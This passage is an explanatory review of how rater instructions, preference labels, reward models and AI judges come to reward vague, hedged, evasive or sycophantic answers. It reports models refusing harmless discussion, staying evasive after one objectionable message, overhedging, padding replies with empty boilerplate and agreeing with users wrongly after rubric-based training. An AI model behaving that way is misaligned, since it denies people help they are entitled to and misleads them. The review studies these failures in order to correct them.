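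The OpenAssistant model does barely better than chance on RewardBench 2, so its scores alone would be weak evidence. But Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer models, led that benchmark when Fein and colleagues tested it. On MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, it scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 46% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher 2% of the time, although admitting doubt about a wrong answer is better than asserting it.

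Human votes on newer models suggest a milder bias. Tentative wording hurt responses only slightly on Arena, and HUMAINE's raters were only slightly less likely to choose the better-calibrated response. These results don't suggest that people penalize doubt as heavily as these reward models do, but they also don't show that people reward a model for being honest about its doubt.

### Empty hedges and informative ones

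A penalty on hedges can do harm, depending on which hedges it removes. Suppose the tenant asks whether the landlord is late in returning the deposit and whether the landlord can keep $300 of it for carpet stains.

| Part of a response | Type | What a penalty on hedges does |
|---|---|---|
| "Outcomes can vary, and you might possibly have a case." | Empty hedge | Discourages a useless answer |
| "I believe the deadline may be somewhere around 21 days." | Needless hedge | Encourages a clearer answer |
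| "You might win. A court will probably reject most of the charge if the carpet was old, but may allow it if it was nearly new." | Informative hedge | Discourages the best answer |
| "You'll win. Landlords can't charge for stains." | Unwarranted confidence | Gives a wrong answer an advantage |

The informative hedge could save the tenant money. Suppose going to court costs $50 in fees and lost time, and the tenant has an 80% chance of recovering the $300 if the carpet was old but only 10% if it was nearly new. Going to court is then worth $240 on average with an old carpet, but only $30, less than the $50 cost, with a nearly new one. A tenant who reads the informative hedge will find out the carpet's age before deciding. One who reads "You'll win" will go to court either way, and the empty hedge doesn't help the tenant decide.

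People can use accurate hedges to decide when to trust an AI. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, players gained a point for relying on a correct AI answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they chose to look it up. Half of the answers were wrong, so trusting all or none of them would earn zero points overall. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time, although the researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants. In another version of the game, players who saw five confident wrong answers early on made the right decision only 86% of the time in later rounds, even though the hedges were accurate by then. Players who saw five needless hedges early on showed no such drop.

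Hedges are less useful when they also appear on correct statements. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong contributions when it did not hedge them, but 34% when the researchers added hedges to exactly those contributions. Acceptance of correct contributions barely changed. When the hedges were based on a measure of the AI's own uncertainty, they appeared on 29 wrong contributions and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by similar amounts for wrong and correct contributions, and neither drop was statistically significant.

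*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people took "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. The tenant therefore learns very little from "It's possible you'll win", even if the doubt is genuine, and would learn more from a rough probability.

A rater usually can't tell from one preference pair whether a model's hedges are reliable. If the rater can't check either answer, choosing the more confident one may be a sensible guess. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions, emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%. But training on the rater's choice encourages the model to drop its hedges, which makes its answers sound better without making them more likely to be right.

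If enough models sound confident regardless of how certain they are, tone stops being a useful clue. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 explain whether political statements were true. They found a correlation of only 0.3 between how assertive each explanation sounded and a separate estimate of the model's certainty. Ulmer and colleagues review research showing that confident people persuade listeners at first but lose credibility when they prove wrong, while trust in people who hedge is more resilient. But a rater who chooses the response "You'll win" will probably never learn how the case ended.

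Rewarding every hedge would not solve the problem, because a model could then hedge everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, has a safeguard against this. It multiplies a description's reward by

$$e^{-0.1 \cdot \max(0,\; n - n_{\text{free}})}$$

where $n$ is the number of hedging expressions, such as "possibly" and "might be", and $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance that grows with the length of the description. Five hedges over the allowance reduce the reward by 39%. The allowance protects occasional doubt, but the formula counts words without checking whether the doubt is warranted.

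An auditor can usually tell whether a hedge is needed by deleting it. "I believe the deadline may be somewhere around 21 days" becomes "The deadline is 21 days", which is still true, so the hedge was needless. "You might win" becomes "You'll win", which nobody can know without the carpet's age, so that hedge was needed. "Outcomes can vary, and you might possibly have a case" becomes "You have a case", with no reason to believe it, so the auditor can label the whole response content-free.

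## What raters are told, and how carefully they judge

A rater who prefers "You'll win" to a careful account of the carpet's age may like confidence, may have followed the developer's instructions, or may have spent ten seconds on the choice. Lambert says that people outside a lab normally never see these instructions. He also says that OpenAI released the InstructGPT instructions and later deleted them, though he recovered a copy.

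### What the published instructions ask for

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) say in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they largely let raters for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset use their own intuitions about what "helpful" means. Raters talked to a model about any task they liked, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. About 20 raters produced roughly 80% of the data, so their tastes had a lot of influence.

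On a linked page, Anthropic gave raters longer instructions, which do count emptiness as a fault. It warned that a model might fill the conversation with "unnecessary chatter". In one example, someone asks how to introduce a new dog to their cat, and the model replies that the pets sound really cute and asks for a description of them. Anthropic called this friendly but indirect, because the model doesn't need the description to start helping. It added that empathy can be helpful to someone in a difficult personal situation, while a practical question needs a concise answer. A rater who had read this page should have rejected the warm response to the tenant.

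The page also asked raters to check specific facts, but Bai, Jones and colleagues did not expect them to do much checking. Raters often preferred replies with broken web links.

Ouyang and colleagues excerpt the InstructGPT guide from their final evaluations, in which raters put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. For the training data, raters put helpfulness first. The guide lists rambling and repeating the question as faults but doesn't mention vagueness in general. It does reject one kind of false hedge. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a model should not reply "It's not totally clear", because she never went.

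One of the guide's rules could favour content-free responses. It allowed raters to prefer a much more helpful response that was slightly less truthful, but not in high-stakes areas such as legal advice. If the specific response to the tenant had given the deadline as 20 days instead of 21, raters following this rule should probably have preferred the vague response, because it contained no errors.

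Lambert told raters in *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023) to choose "whatever answer you personally find more useful". He listed only two content faults, and one of them is a kind of empty response that says it can do the task but doesn't.

NVIDIA asked its raters for more detail. For *HelpSteer* (2023), they scored each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept these five scores, each from 0 to 4, and published the full guidelines. Correctness includes completeness, and raters can tick a box for "Key information is missing". That box fits the vague response to the tenant well, since the response is true but omits the deadline. The guidelines don't reward length for its own sake. In an example with a yes-or-no question, "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and a full sentence with the same meaning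 gets 3.

The raters also said which of the two responses was better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes those choices and the rules for making them. Under these rules, following the user's instructions comes first, then correctness, formatting and clarity.

| Instructions | Is emptiness a fault? | Must raters check facts? |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, longer version (Bai, Jones and colleagues) | Yes: chatter and needless questions | Yes, for specific claims |
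| InstructGPT, final evaluations (Ouyang and colleagues) | Partly: rambling and repetition | Accuracy counts, but the excerpt has no request to look things up |
| Comparison guide (Lambert) | Partly: offering to do the task without doing it | Light research on unfamiliar topics, or skip |
| HelpSteer2 scores (Wang, Dong and colleagues) | Yes: missing key information | Raters mark low confidence if they can't verify a key claim |
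| HelpSteer2 choices (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues) | Partly: incomplete answers and irrelevant padding | Yes, by searching the internet when unsure |

All five therefore discourage some kind of emptiness, but none explains how to recognise a vague answer that looks complete. In NVIDIA's example of a clear preference, a user asks about the benefits of renewable energy. One response mentions cleaner air and better public health, and the other mentions clean energy and conserving resources for future generations. Both are about as general as the earlier sentence on the benefits of exercise. NVIDIA reasonably prefers the one with slightly more information, but a rater could learn from this example that such generalities are good enough.

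### Two early cases of rewarding less content

Some instructions to raters may have made responses emptier. Ouyang and colleagues think a pumpkin would probably explode if you fired a cannonball at it at high speed. When a user asked what would happen, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed factors such as the ball's size, weight and density, and then said the pumpkin might break.

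They suspect that this overhedging came partly from their own instructions. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may then have favoured responses that hedged even when there was little to be unsure about, and the reward model would have learned from those choices.

This explanation is plausible, but Ouyang and colleagues did not test it by collecting labels without the instruction. Anthropic also praised humility in its longer instructions, yet hedged responses were slightly less common among the winners in the four datasets that Zhou and colleagues pooled, which included HH-RLHF. Under NVIDIA's later, narrower rule, raters should prefer the response that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definitive answer. A rater following this rule would reward the honest answer about the carpet stains but not the hedge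 about the pumpkin.

Anthropic had a clearer problem with the harmless half of HH-RLHF. Raters tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and then picked the more harmful of its two replies, so the other reply counted as the better one. "I can't answer that" is almost never the more harmful reply, so it would nearly always have counted as better, even when the alternative was a thoughtful refusal that explained what was wrong with the request.

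*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) reports that raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The resulting models often refused to discuss controversial questions, and they could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable message. When a user asked how to get rid of homeless people, one model said it didn't understand the question.

For later tests, Anthropic told raters to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent of two equally harmless replies. In these tests, the harmlessness score of the model trained on both halves of HH-RLHF fell late in training, and its lead over a model trained only to be helpful was much smaller than in the earlier study. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues attribute both changes to the new instructions, which penalised evasion.

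That is some of the best evidence that instructions can change whether raters prefer an empty reply, but Anthropic had also switched to a different company's raters and changed how it trained the models, so the effect of the instructions can't be separated from those changes. The new instructions applied only to the tests, so the results don't show what a model would have learned from labels collected under those instructions.

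To fix this, Anthropic had an AI model label the harmlessness pairs using written principles. This nearly eliminated evasion, but models trained too long on the new labels added empty boilerplate, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to hostile prompts. The researchers rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction. The responses seemed to improve, although the researchers judged this only by reading them. These cases date from 2022 and are weak evidence about how often current models hedge or evade.

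### When raters have no settled preference

Better instructions can't help much if a rater has no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea of non-attitudes to a 1964 study by Philip Converse. He found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Later researchers found that offering an "I don't know" option greatly changes survey results.

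One participant in PRISM, a preference dataset, rated the same exchange three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The user said "Hello" and the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The participant had to give a score even though a greeting contains almost nothing to judge.

People can also construct a preference on the spot. Their reasons are real, but different ones come to mind on different occasions. Another PRISM participant scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A rater comparing the responses to the tenant might notice the sympathy one day and the missing deadline the next.

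Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had given scores at least 15 points apart to identical content. They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% doesn't apply to PRISM's ratings as a whole. Among all pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, about 20% had scores at least 15 points apart.

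In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were, removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not simply cancel out. However, someone who gives nearly every prompt a 95 will look consistent without having thought much about any of them, so consistency may partly measure how people use the scale. The 18.6% also doesn't measure how many preference labels reward empty responses, because annotators rated prompts, not responses.

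*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to the usual task. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Pairs | Same response preferred again |
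|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 74% |
| Slightly better | 29 | 59% |
| All | 75 | 68% |

These participants judged answers to their own questions, so a lack of personal interest can't explain all the inconsistency. But the sample is small, and the overall figure has a margin of error of at least 11 points. Participants could also answer "about the same", and anyone who switched to that answer counted as inconsistent even though they hadn't reversed their choice.

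To see what 68% might mean for labels, suppose that each rater has a settled preference in every pair and that each judgement matches it with probability $p$. Two judgements agree if both match it or both miss it:

$$p^2 + (1 - p)^2 = 0.68$$

This gives $p = 0.8$, so one judgement in five would go against the rater's settled preference. Suppose raters' settled preferences favour a specific response over an empty one in 90% of pairs. The specific response would then win in only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of the labelled pairs. The empty response would win 26% of the time instead of 10%, although raters' settled preferences had not changed.

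A reward model trained on these labels would still prefer the specific response, but less strongly. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 90% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 2.20, and a 74% win rate to a gap of 1.05.

The effect could be worse if careless raters miss some qualities more than others. Anyone can notice "I'm so sorry you're going through this" in a second, but checking the 21-day deadline takes a search. A hurried rater might respond to the warmth and miss the substance. The repeat test doesn't show whether this happens, because it compared responses that used personal information with responses that didn't. A useful repeat test would pair warm, empty responses with plain, informative ones and check whether the empty ones win more often when raters have less time.

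### Changing the task

NVIDIA's raters disagreed a good deal even though they had detailed rules. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured agreement among the original judgements at 0.49, using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.84. But discarding outlying judgements raises agreement however carelessly people judged. The filtering can also remove pairs on which one rater sensibly valued kindness and another valued information.

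Selecting raters by how often they agree with others has a similar drawback. When Bai, Jones and colleagues had raters review one another's conversations, people who discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the replies were harder to compare. Removing those raters might have left a dataset with more small talk.

Separate scores should help in principle, because a rater can give the warm response credit for its tone and still mark it down for missing information. Wang, Dong and colleagues found that agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 during the project and to 0.79 after a final round of filtering. They clarified the guidelines, but they also added reviewers, removed unreliable raters and kept only the most similar scores. In all, they excluded about half of the annotations, so we can't tell how much the clearer guidelines contributed.

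The correlation between helpfulness and verbosity scores was only 0.06, so these raters did not simply reward long answers. Helpfulness and correctness were nearly the same measurement, with a correlation of 0.94. Since correctness includes completeness, a low correctness score could mean that a response was false or that it left out most of what the user needed. The tick-box for missing information separates these two faults, which makes it more useful than the score for finding content-free responses.

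NVIDIA also required raters to explain their choices in writing. The raters rarely cited style or sycophancy, which is mildly reassuring, but someone who liked a response's sympathy may not realise that it influenced them, or may prefer to give a more respectable reason. The explanations are probably most useful to auditors, who can check whether a reason such as "more detailed" refers to anything in the response.

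Neither separate scores nor written reasons improved the reward models much on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. Its Chat-Hard section compares good conversational responses with even better ones.

| What the model learned from | RewardBench overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| All five scores | 92.4 | 85.5 |
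| Choice only, in a model that names the better response | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| Choice with written reasons | 88.1 | 82.2 |

The extra information slightly lowered the overall result and slightly raised the Chat-Hard result, but the differences may be too small to mean much. RewardBench doesn't score informativeness separately, so extra scores or reasons could still have helped with empty responses.

A "neither" option can deal with pairs in which both responses are empty, but only if it covers useless responses as well as wrong ones. NVIDIA's raters could mark both responses as invalid, and the researchers excluded those judgements. The guidelines reserve this option for egregious failures, such as two wrong answers about the time in Singapore. If both responses follow the prompt without a critical error, raters must choose one, so they would probably still have to pick a winner from two vague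 but true responses about deposits.

HH-RLHF had a rough equivalent. Anthropic told raters to click near the middle of the scale when both replies were equally bad, and it left out any pair with the weakest possible preference. A rater who followed this advice could keep a pair of empty replies out of the dataset, but this would not correct a pair in which a rater preferred an empty reply to a specific one.

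Raters might also judge better with more time or expertise. Bai, Jones and colleagues found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations when they paid people by the hour instead of by the task, but workers paid by the task were faster and produced about 80% of the data. This finding was an impression of the conversations, not a measurement of the labels. A housing lawyer would presumably spot the missing deadline sooner than most people. But people without legal training can also see that "explore other options" names no options, so expertise probably matters more for catching false answers than empty ones. Asking raters to check facts may not be enough, since Hosking and colleagues' raters were told to do so and still missed most of the errors.

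Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instructions affect the labels. Neither Anthropic's change of instructions nor NVIDIA's revisions can settle that question, because other things changed at the same time and neither company measured informativeness. Researchers could test the effect directly by randomly assigning raters to two groups and showing both groups the same pairs of responses, one empty and one substantive. Only one group would get an extra instruction: "Prefer the response that gives the user more they can use or check, unless they asked only for comfort."

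If the empty response won 24% of the time under the usual instructions, as in the invented audit, about 390 judgements per group would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 16%. They would need more judgements if each rater judged many pairs. They should also include prompts like the one from the tenant who had just lost in court, to check that raters don't start choosing legal advice for someone who wanted sympathy.

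## What reward models and AI judges learn from the labels

Even if raters mostly reject empty responses, a reward model trained on their labels may not. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how five features affected the preferences of four reward models and three AI judges: vagueness, length, jargon, sycophancy and structure (list formatting). They compared the results with people's choices on the same responses, then looked in the training data for the source of the differences.

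### Rewriting a response twice

Comparing a reward model's average scores for vague and specific responses can't show whether vagueness itself raises the score, because the vague responses might also be longer or better written. We could instead have a language model make each response vaguer and change nothing else, but language models usually change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always fixed typing errors as well, whatever it was asked to change.

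Their solution is to rewrite the response a second time, undoing the first change, and then to compare the two rewritten versions. Here is how that might work for the specific response to the tenant, with invented scores:

| Version | Typing errors? | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, specific | Yes | 2.0 |
| First rewrite, vague | No | 2.3 |
| Second rewrite, specific again | No | 2.8 |

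Comparing the two rewrites shows that vagueness lowers the reward model's score by 0.5 points. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that vagueness raises the score by 0.3 points, because the first rewrite also fixed the typing errors, which added 0.8 points.

The method assumes that the accidental changes are the same, on average, in both directions, and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on how vague the response is. Fixing typos probably meets both conditions. But if the rewriter added headings whenever it made a response vague and removed them whenever it made one specific, the comparison would measure the effect of headings as well as vagueness.

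Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o for both rewrites. For the vague version, they told it to touch on a wide range of aspects without enough detail. For the specific version, they told it to pick the most relevant aspect and explain it in more depth, at roughly the same length.

### Measuring skew and miscalibration

For each pair $i$, let $\Delta s_i$ be the vague version's score minus the specific version's. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most of the human raters preferred the vague version and 0 if they didn't. For $N$ pairs, the two measures are

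$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Skew is how often the model prefers the vague version, and miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority disagree. Five invented pairs show the difference:

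| Pair | Score, specific | Score, vague | Model prefers | People prefer | Disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | Vague | Specific | Yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Vague | Specific | Yes |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | Specific | Specific | No |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | Vague | Vague | No |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Specific | Vague | Yes |

The model rates the vague version higher in three of five pairs, so its skew is 60%. People prefer it in two, so their skew is 40%. The model's and people's rankings differ on three pairs, so miscalibration is 60%, even though the skews are only 20 points apart.

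Skew doesn't measure the size of the score gap, so it can make a reward model look more biased than its labels. Suppose raters choose lists over prose 55% of the time, whatever the question. A reward model that learned this perfectly would score every list 0.2 points higher than prose, because that gap corresponds to 55% in the Bradley-Terry formula. Its skew would be 100%. So a model with a higher skew than people may have learned their preference accurately. But this can't explain a model that gives higher scores to the responses most people reject.

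### Vagueness and the other four features

The reward models favoured the vague version of an answer in about 61% of pairs, while a rough calculation from the study's averages suggests that people favoured it in only 10% to 20%. The models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of pairs, about as often as random choices would have. Given these rates, in most of the disagreements the model must have preferred the vague answer and people the specific one.

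| Feature | Reward models favoured the version with more of it | People favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 61% | Roughly 10–20% |
| Length | 60% | 34% |
| Jargon | 48% | 21% |
| Structure | 90% | About the same |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

Structure had the lowest miscalibration, at 12.6%, because people liked lists too. The average across all five features was 39.4%.

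The three AI judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also differed sharply from people on vagueness and length. Unlike the reward models, they strongly favoured sycophancy, choosing the more agreeable version roughly 75% to 85% of the time. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly the amount of a feature correlated with each choice, on a scale from −1 to 1. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was slightly negative for people (−0.12) and moderately positive for reward models (+0.36). Careless raters would shrink the human figure towards zero but wouldn't change its sign. The averages combine vagueness with list formatting, which people liked, so they are weaker evidence about content-free responses than the results for vagueness alone.

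### The people who judged the vague answers

For the other four features, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific and collected three judgements of each pair. For vagueness, the raters were three of the study's authors. The vagueness questions were about natural language processing, the authors' field, and often required specialist knowledge.

The human result is less convincing because the authors knew what the study was testing and could probably recognise the vague versions at a glance. They also knew the subject well, so a broad overview would tell them almost nothing new.

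One question was how researchers in the field had studied the generation of clarification questions, which sounds like a request for an overview. The specific answer concentrated on dialogue systems and neural networks, while the vague one had eight short labelled points on topics such as data, evaluation and applications. The paper rates the specific answer as better, but the reward model scored the vague one higher. A newcomer to the subject might reasonably have preferred the vague answer too, at least as a list of things to look up.

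Ordinary raters would probably agree with the authors on everyday advice. Movva and colleagues found that direct answers with specific details did well in every dataset they compared, and a tenant can notice without legal training that a response names no deadline. On technical questions the gap would probably be smaller, because a rater who can't judge the details may give credit for covering more topics. Repeating the study with ordinary raters and everyday questions would settle this at low cost.

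The study's authors, who rated the pairs themselves, agreed fairly well on vagueness but only about as often as chance would predict on sycophancy and length. The study's agreement score gives a pair 1 if all three raters chose the same response and two thirds if they split two to one. Raters choosing at random would score about 74%, allowing for occasional ties. Vagueness scored 85.7%, which means the raters were unanimous on about 57% of the pairs. Sycophancy scored 74.1% and length 71.9%. The human majority on those two may therefore be mostly noise, so we can learn little from a model's disagreement with it.

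### Who labelled the training data

All four reward models were trained on the second version of a preference dataset from the company Skywork, which contains about 77,000 pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues audited 2,500 of these pairs. When only one response was a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. The researchers describe these as human choices and suggest that the reward models exaggerated them.

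But people made few of the choices. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the sources of the first version, which had 81,973 pairs:

| Source | Pairs | How the winner was decided |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | Scores from ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Human ratings |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | A rule about refusals |

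Liu and colleagues list the annotator for WildGuardMix as "Human", but this seems to be a mistake. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) say in *WildGuard* that GPT-4 labelled the model-written responses in their training data and that people checked a sample of 500 items. Liu and colleagues then turned those labels into preference pairs without anyone comparing the two responses. They ranked the refusal higher if the prompt was harmful and lower if it was harmless.

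HelpSteer2 is the only remaining source labelled by people. It makes up roughly 9% of the dataset's second version, which dropped about 5,000 Magpie pairs. If the 2,500 audited pairs were a random sample, people had labelled only about 235 of them.

The audit therefore mostly measured ArmoRM's preferences. ArmoRM scored five responses to each Magpie prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the pair. About half of the Magpie pairs are mathematics problems and only 8% are requests for advice, so some of the lists may have scored higher because they set out a calculation clearly. Bharadwaj and colleagues could separate human from AI preferences by repeating their count on the HelpSteer2 pairs alone.

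The audit also found no sign that the labels rewarded vagueness. Vagueness had a similar correlation with the training labels as with the authors' choices, and the authors usually rejected vague answers. So the reward models seem to have learned to favor vagueness from labels that, if anything, disfavored it.

Vague answers may score well partly because of their formatting. The vague answer about clarification questions was a list of labelled points, while the specific one was prose, and these reward models favoured structured answers 90% of the time. If GPT-4o often formatted vague answers as lists, the second rewrite wouldn't have cancelled the difference, and part of the preference for vagueness would be a preference for lists. Removing the formatting from both versions and scoring them again would show how large that part is.

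### How few biased pairs it takes

A reward model can learn a preference from very few examples. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with 71,600 preference pairs from which they had removed every response containing a list. They then added a few pairs in which the two responses were identical except that the winner had a list. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs of the same kind.

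| Training data | Reward model favoured the list |
|---|---|
| No lists | 51% |
| 0.14% list pairs (about 100) | 71.5% |
| 0.70% list pairs (about 500) | 77.5% |
| 1.40% list pairs (about 1,000) | 79.5% |

They did the same with bold text, and 0.70% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. A chat model trained with the biased reward models produced more lists and bold text.

These percentages make reward models look more fragile than they probably are. The added pairs were the only ones with lists, so nothing in the other 99% of the data contradicted them. In ordinary data, responses with lists sometimes lose. Empty responses also lose. In the invented audit of 1,000 pairs, they lost three times as often as they won, so the few bad labels would be outnumbered by good ones. A list is also easier for a model to detect than a lack of substance.

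A type of empty response that appears rarely but nearly always wins would be more worrying. If only 100 pairs in a large dataset contain a particular soothing formula, and the response with the formula wins in 95 of them, an average over the whole dataset would not reveal this. An auditor should therefore calculate win rates separately for each type of empty response.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ArmoRM, the source of most of Skywork's labels. It scored the version with bold text higher in 98% of pairs, but scored the version with a list higher only about as often as chance (50.5%). A dataset labelled by one reward model can pass that model's biases to every reward model trained on it.

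### Repairing a reward model with new pairs

Because a few hundred consistent pairs can create a preference, they should also be able to remove one. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this with a method called counterfactual data augmentation. For vagueness, it has four steps:

1. Find pairs in which neither response is vague.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to make it vague.
3. Pair the original winner with this vague version, and label the original as the winner.
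4. Train the reward model further on 1,000 such pairs.

This method keeps the existing labels, unlike the relabelling that Movva and colleagues tried on Arena. Vagueness miscalibration fell by 22.8 points (95% confidence interval roughly 9 to 36), and the models favoured vague answers about 30 points less often. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

The results for the other features were mixed. Jargon miscalibration fell by 17 points and length miscalibration by only 3, while sycophancy miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers repaired each feature in a separate copy of the model and trained the sycophancy copy on 500 pairs about sycophancy, so the vagueness repair did not cause the rise. The reward models had already favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did, and the repair pushed them further from the human rate. The rise could also be chance, since its confidence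 interval runs from −11 to +19 points, and the raters had barely agreed about sycophancy.

The vagueness result is encouraging, but GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both the training pairs and the test, following the same instructions, which made the test easier. The repaired models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's broad overviews and still give high scores to other vague answers, such as "you deserve fair treatment". Their training also included no pairs in which the vague answer was better, such as "within a few weeks" against a confident but wrong "90 days".

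Correcting a reward model's bias can create the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues tested newer reward models whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers. They gave the models correct solutions to school mathematics problems, in short and long versions averaging 171 and 477 words, alongside wrong solutions of about 184 words. Several of these models were more likely to prefer the wrong solution when the correct one was long. Correcting a preference for vague answers could similarly make a model favor concrete details too much. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a test for AI judges that counts an undue preference for concreteness as a bias, since an irrelevant statistic can make an answer look better than it is.

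Fixing one fault can also make another worse once a chat model trains on the scores. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. Its responses became shorter but also sounded more confident, and its answers to open trivia questions became less accurate. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. A penalty on vagueness might similarly encourage a model to invent a deadline for the tenant. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chat model on their repaired reward models, so we don't know whether this would happen. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution.

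### When the judge's instructions reward agreement

An AI judge can also provide the reward directly by following a written rubric instead of human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rubrics based on appealing values, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, would teach a model to agree with users when it shouldn't.

For each of 20 values, researchers had Claude Opus write two rubrics for an AI judge, one emphasising the value and one emphasising its opposite. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric penalised responses that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

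The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each rubric and tested it on 3,328 messages that invited unwarranted agreement.

| Rubric | Inappropriate agreement after training |
|---|---|
| Emphasised the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Suppressed the value | 36.93% |

Emphasising a value raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 points compared with suppressing it, and by about 2 points compared with the neutral rubric. The gap between emphasising and suppressing was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The overall gap was still growing when training stopped, rising from 1.07 points after 250 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

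The researchers chose values that seemed likely to cause trouble. When they picked 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric can cause this problem, but not how often real rubrics do. It also measured agreement, which differs from emptiness because a response can endorse a bad plan in great detail.

The wording of the rubrics looks like the easiest part to fix. A rubric for supportiveness could reward a response that acknowledges the tenant's frustration and then gives the deadline. If it rewarded validation without requiring anything the tenant can use, the judge would give the warm but empty response a high score.

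### How much of the fault lies in the labels

The preference for structure is the one the reward models most clearly learned from their labels. The labels favoured lists, people liked them too, and the models agreed with people on nearly nine pairs in ten. The labels can't fully explain the models' preference for vagueness, because the labels didn't favour it.

Some of the difference may come from how training works. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, a theoretical analysis, shows that standard training methods make a model rely on irrelevant features through two channels. The first is an imbalance in how often the feature appears among winners, and the second is a correlation between the feature and qualities that matter. Through the second, a reward model could learn to score broad overviews highly because good answers in its data also tended to cover many points,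 even if no rater ever chose an answer for being vague.

A reward model's scores also depend on the language model it was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers found such differences again when they trained their own reward models on identical data, including Skywork's. A developer could therefore get a reward model that scores warm language higher just by starting from a different base model.

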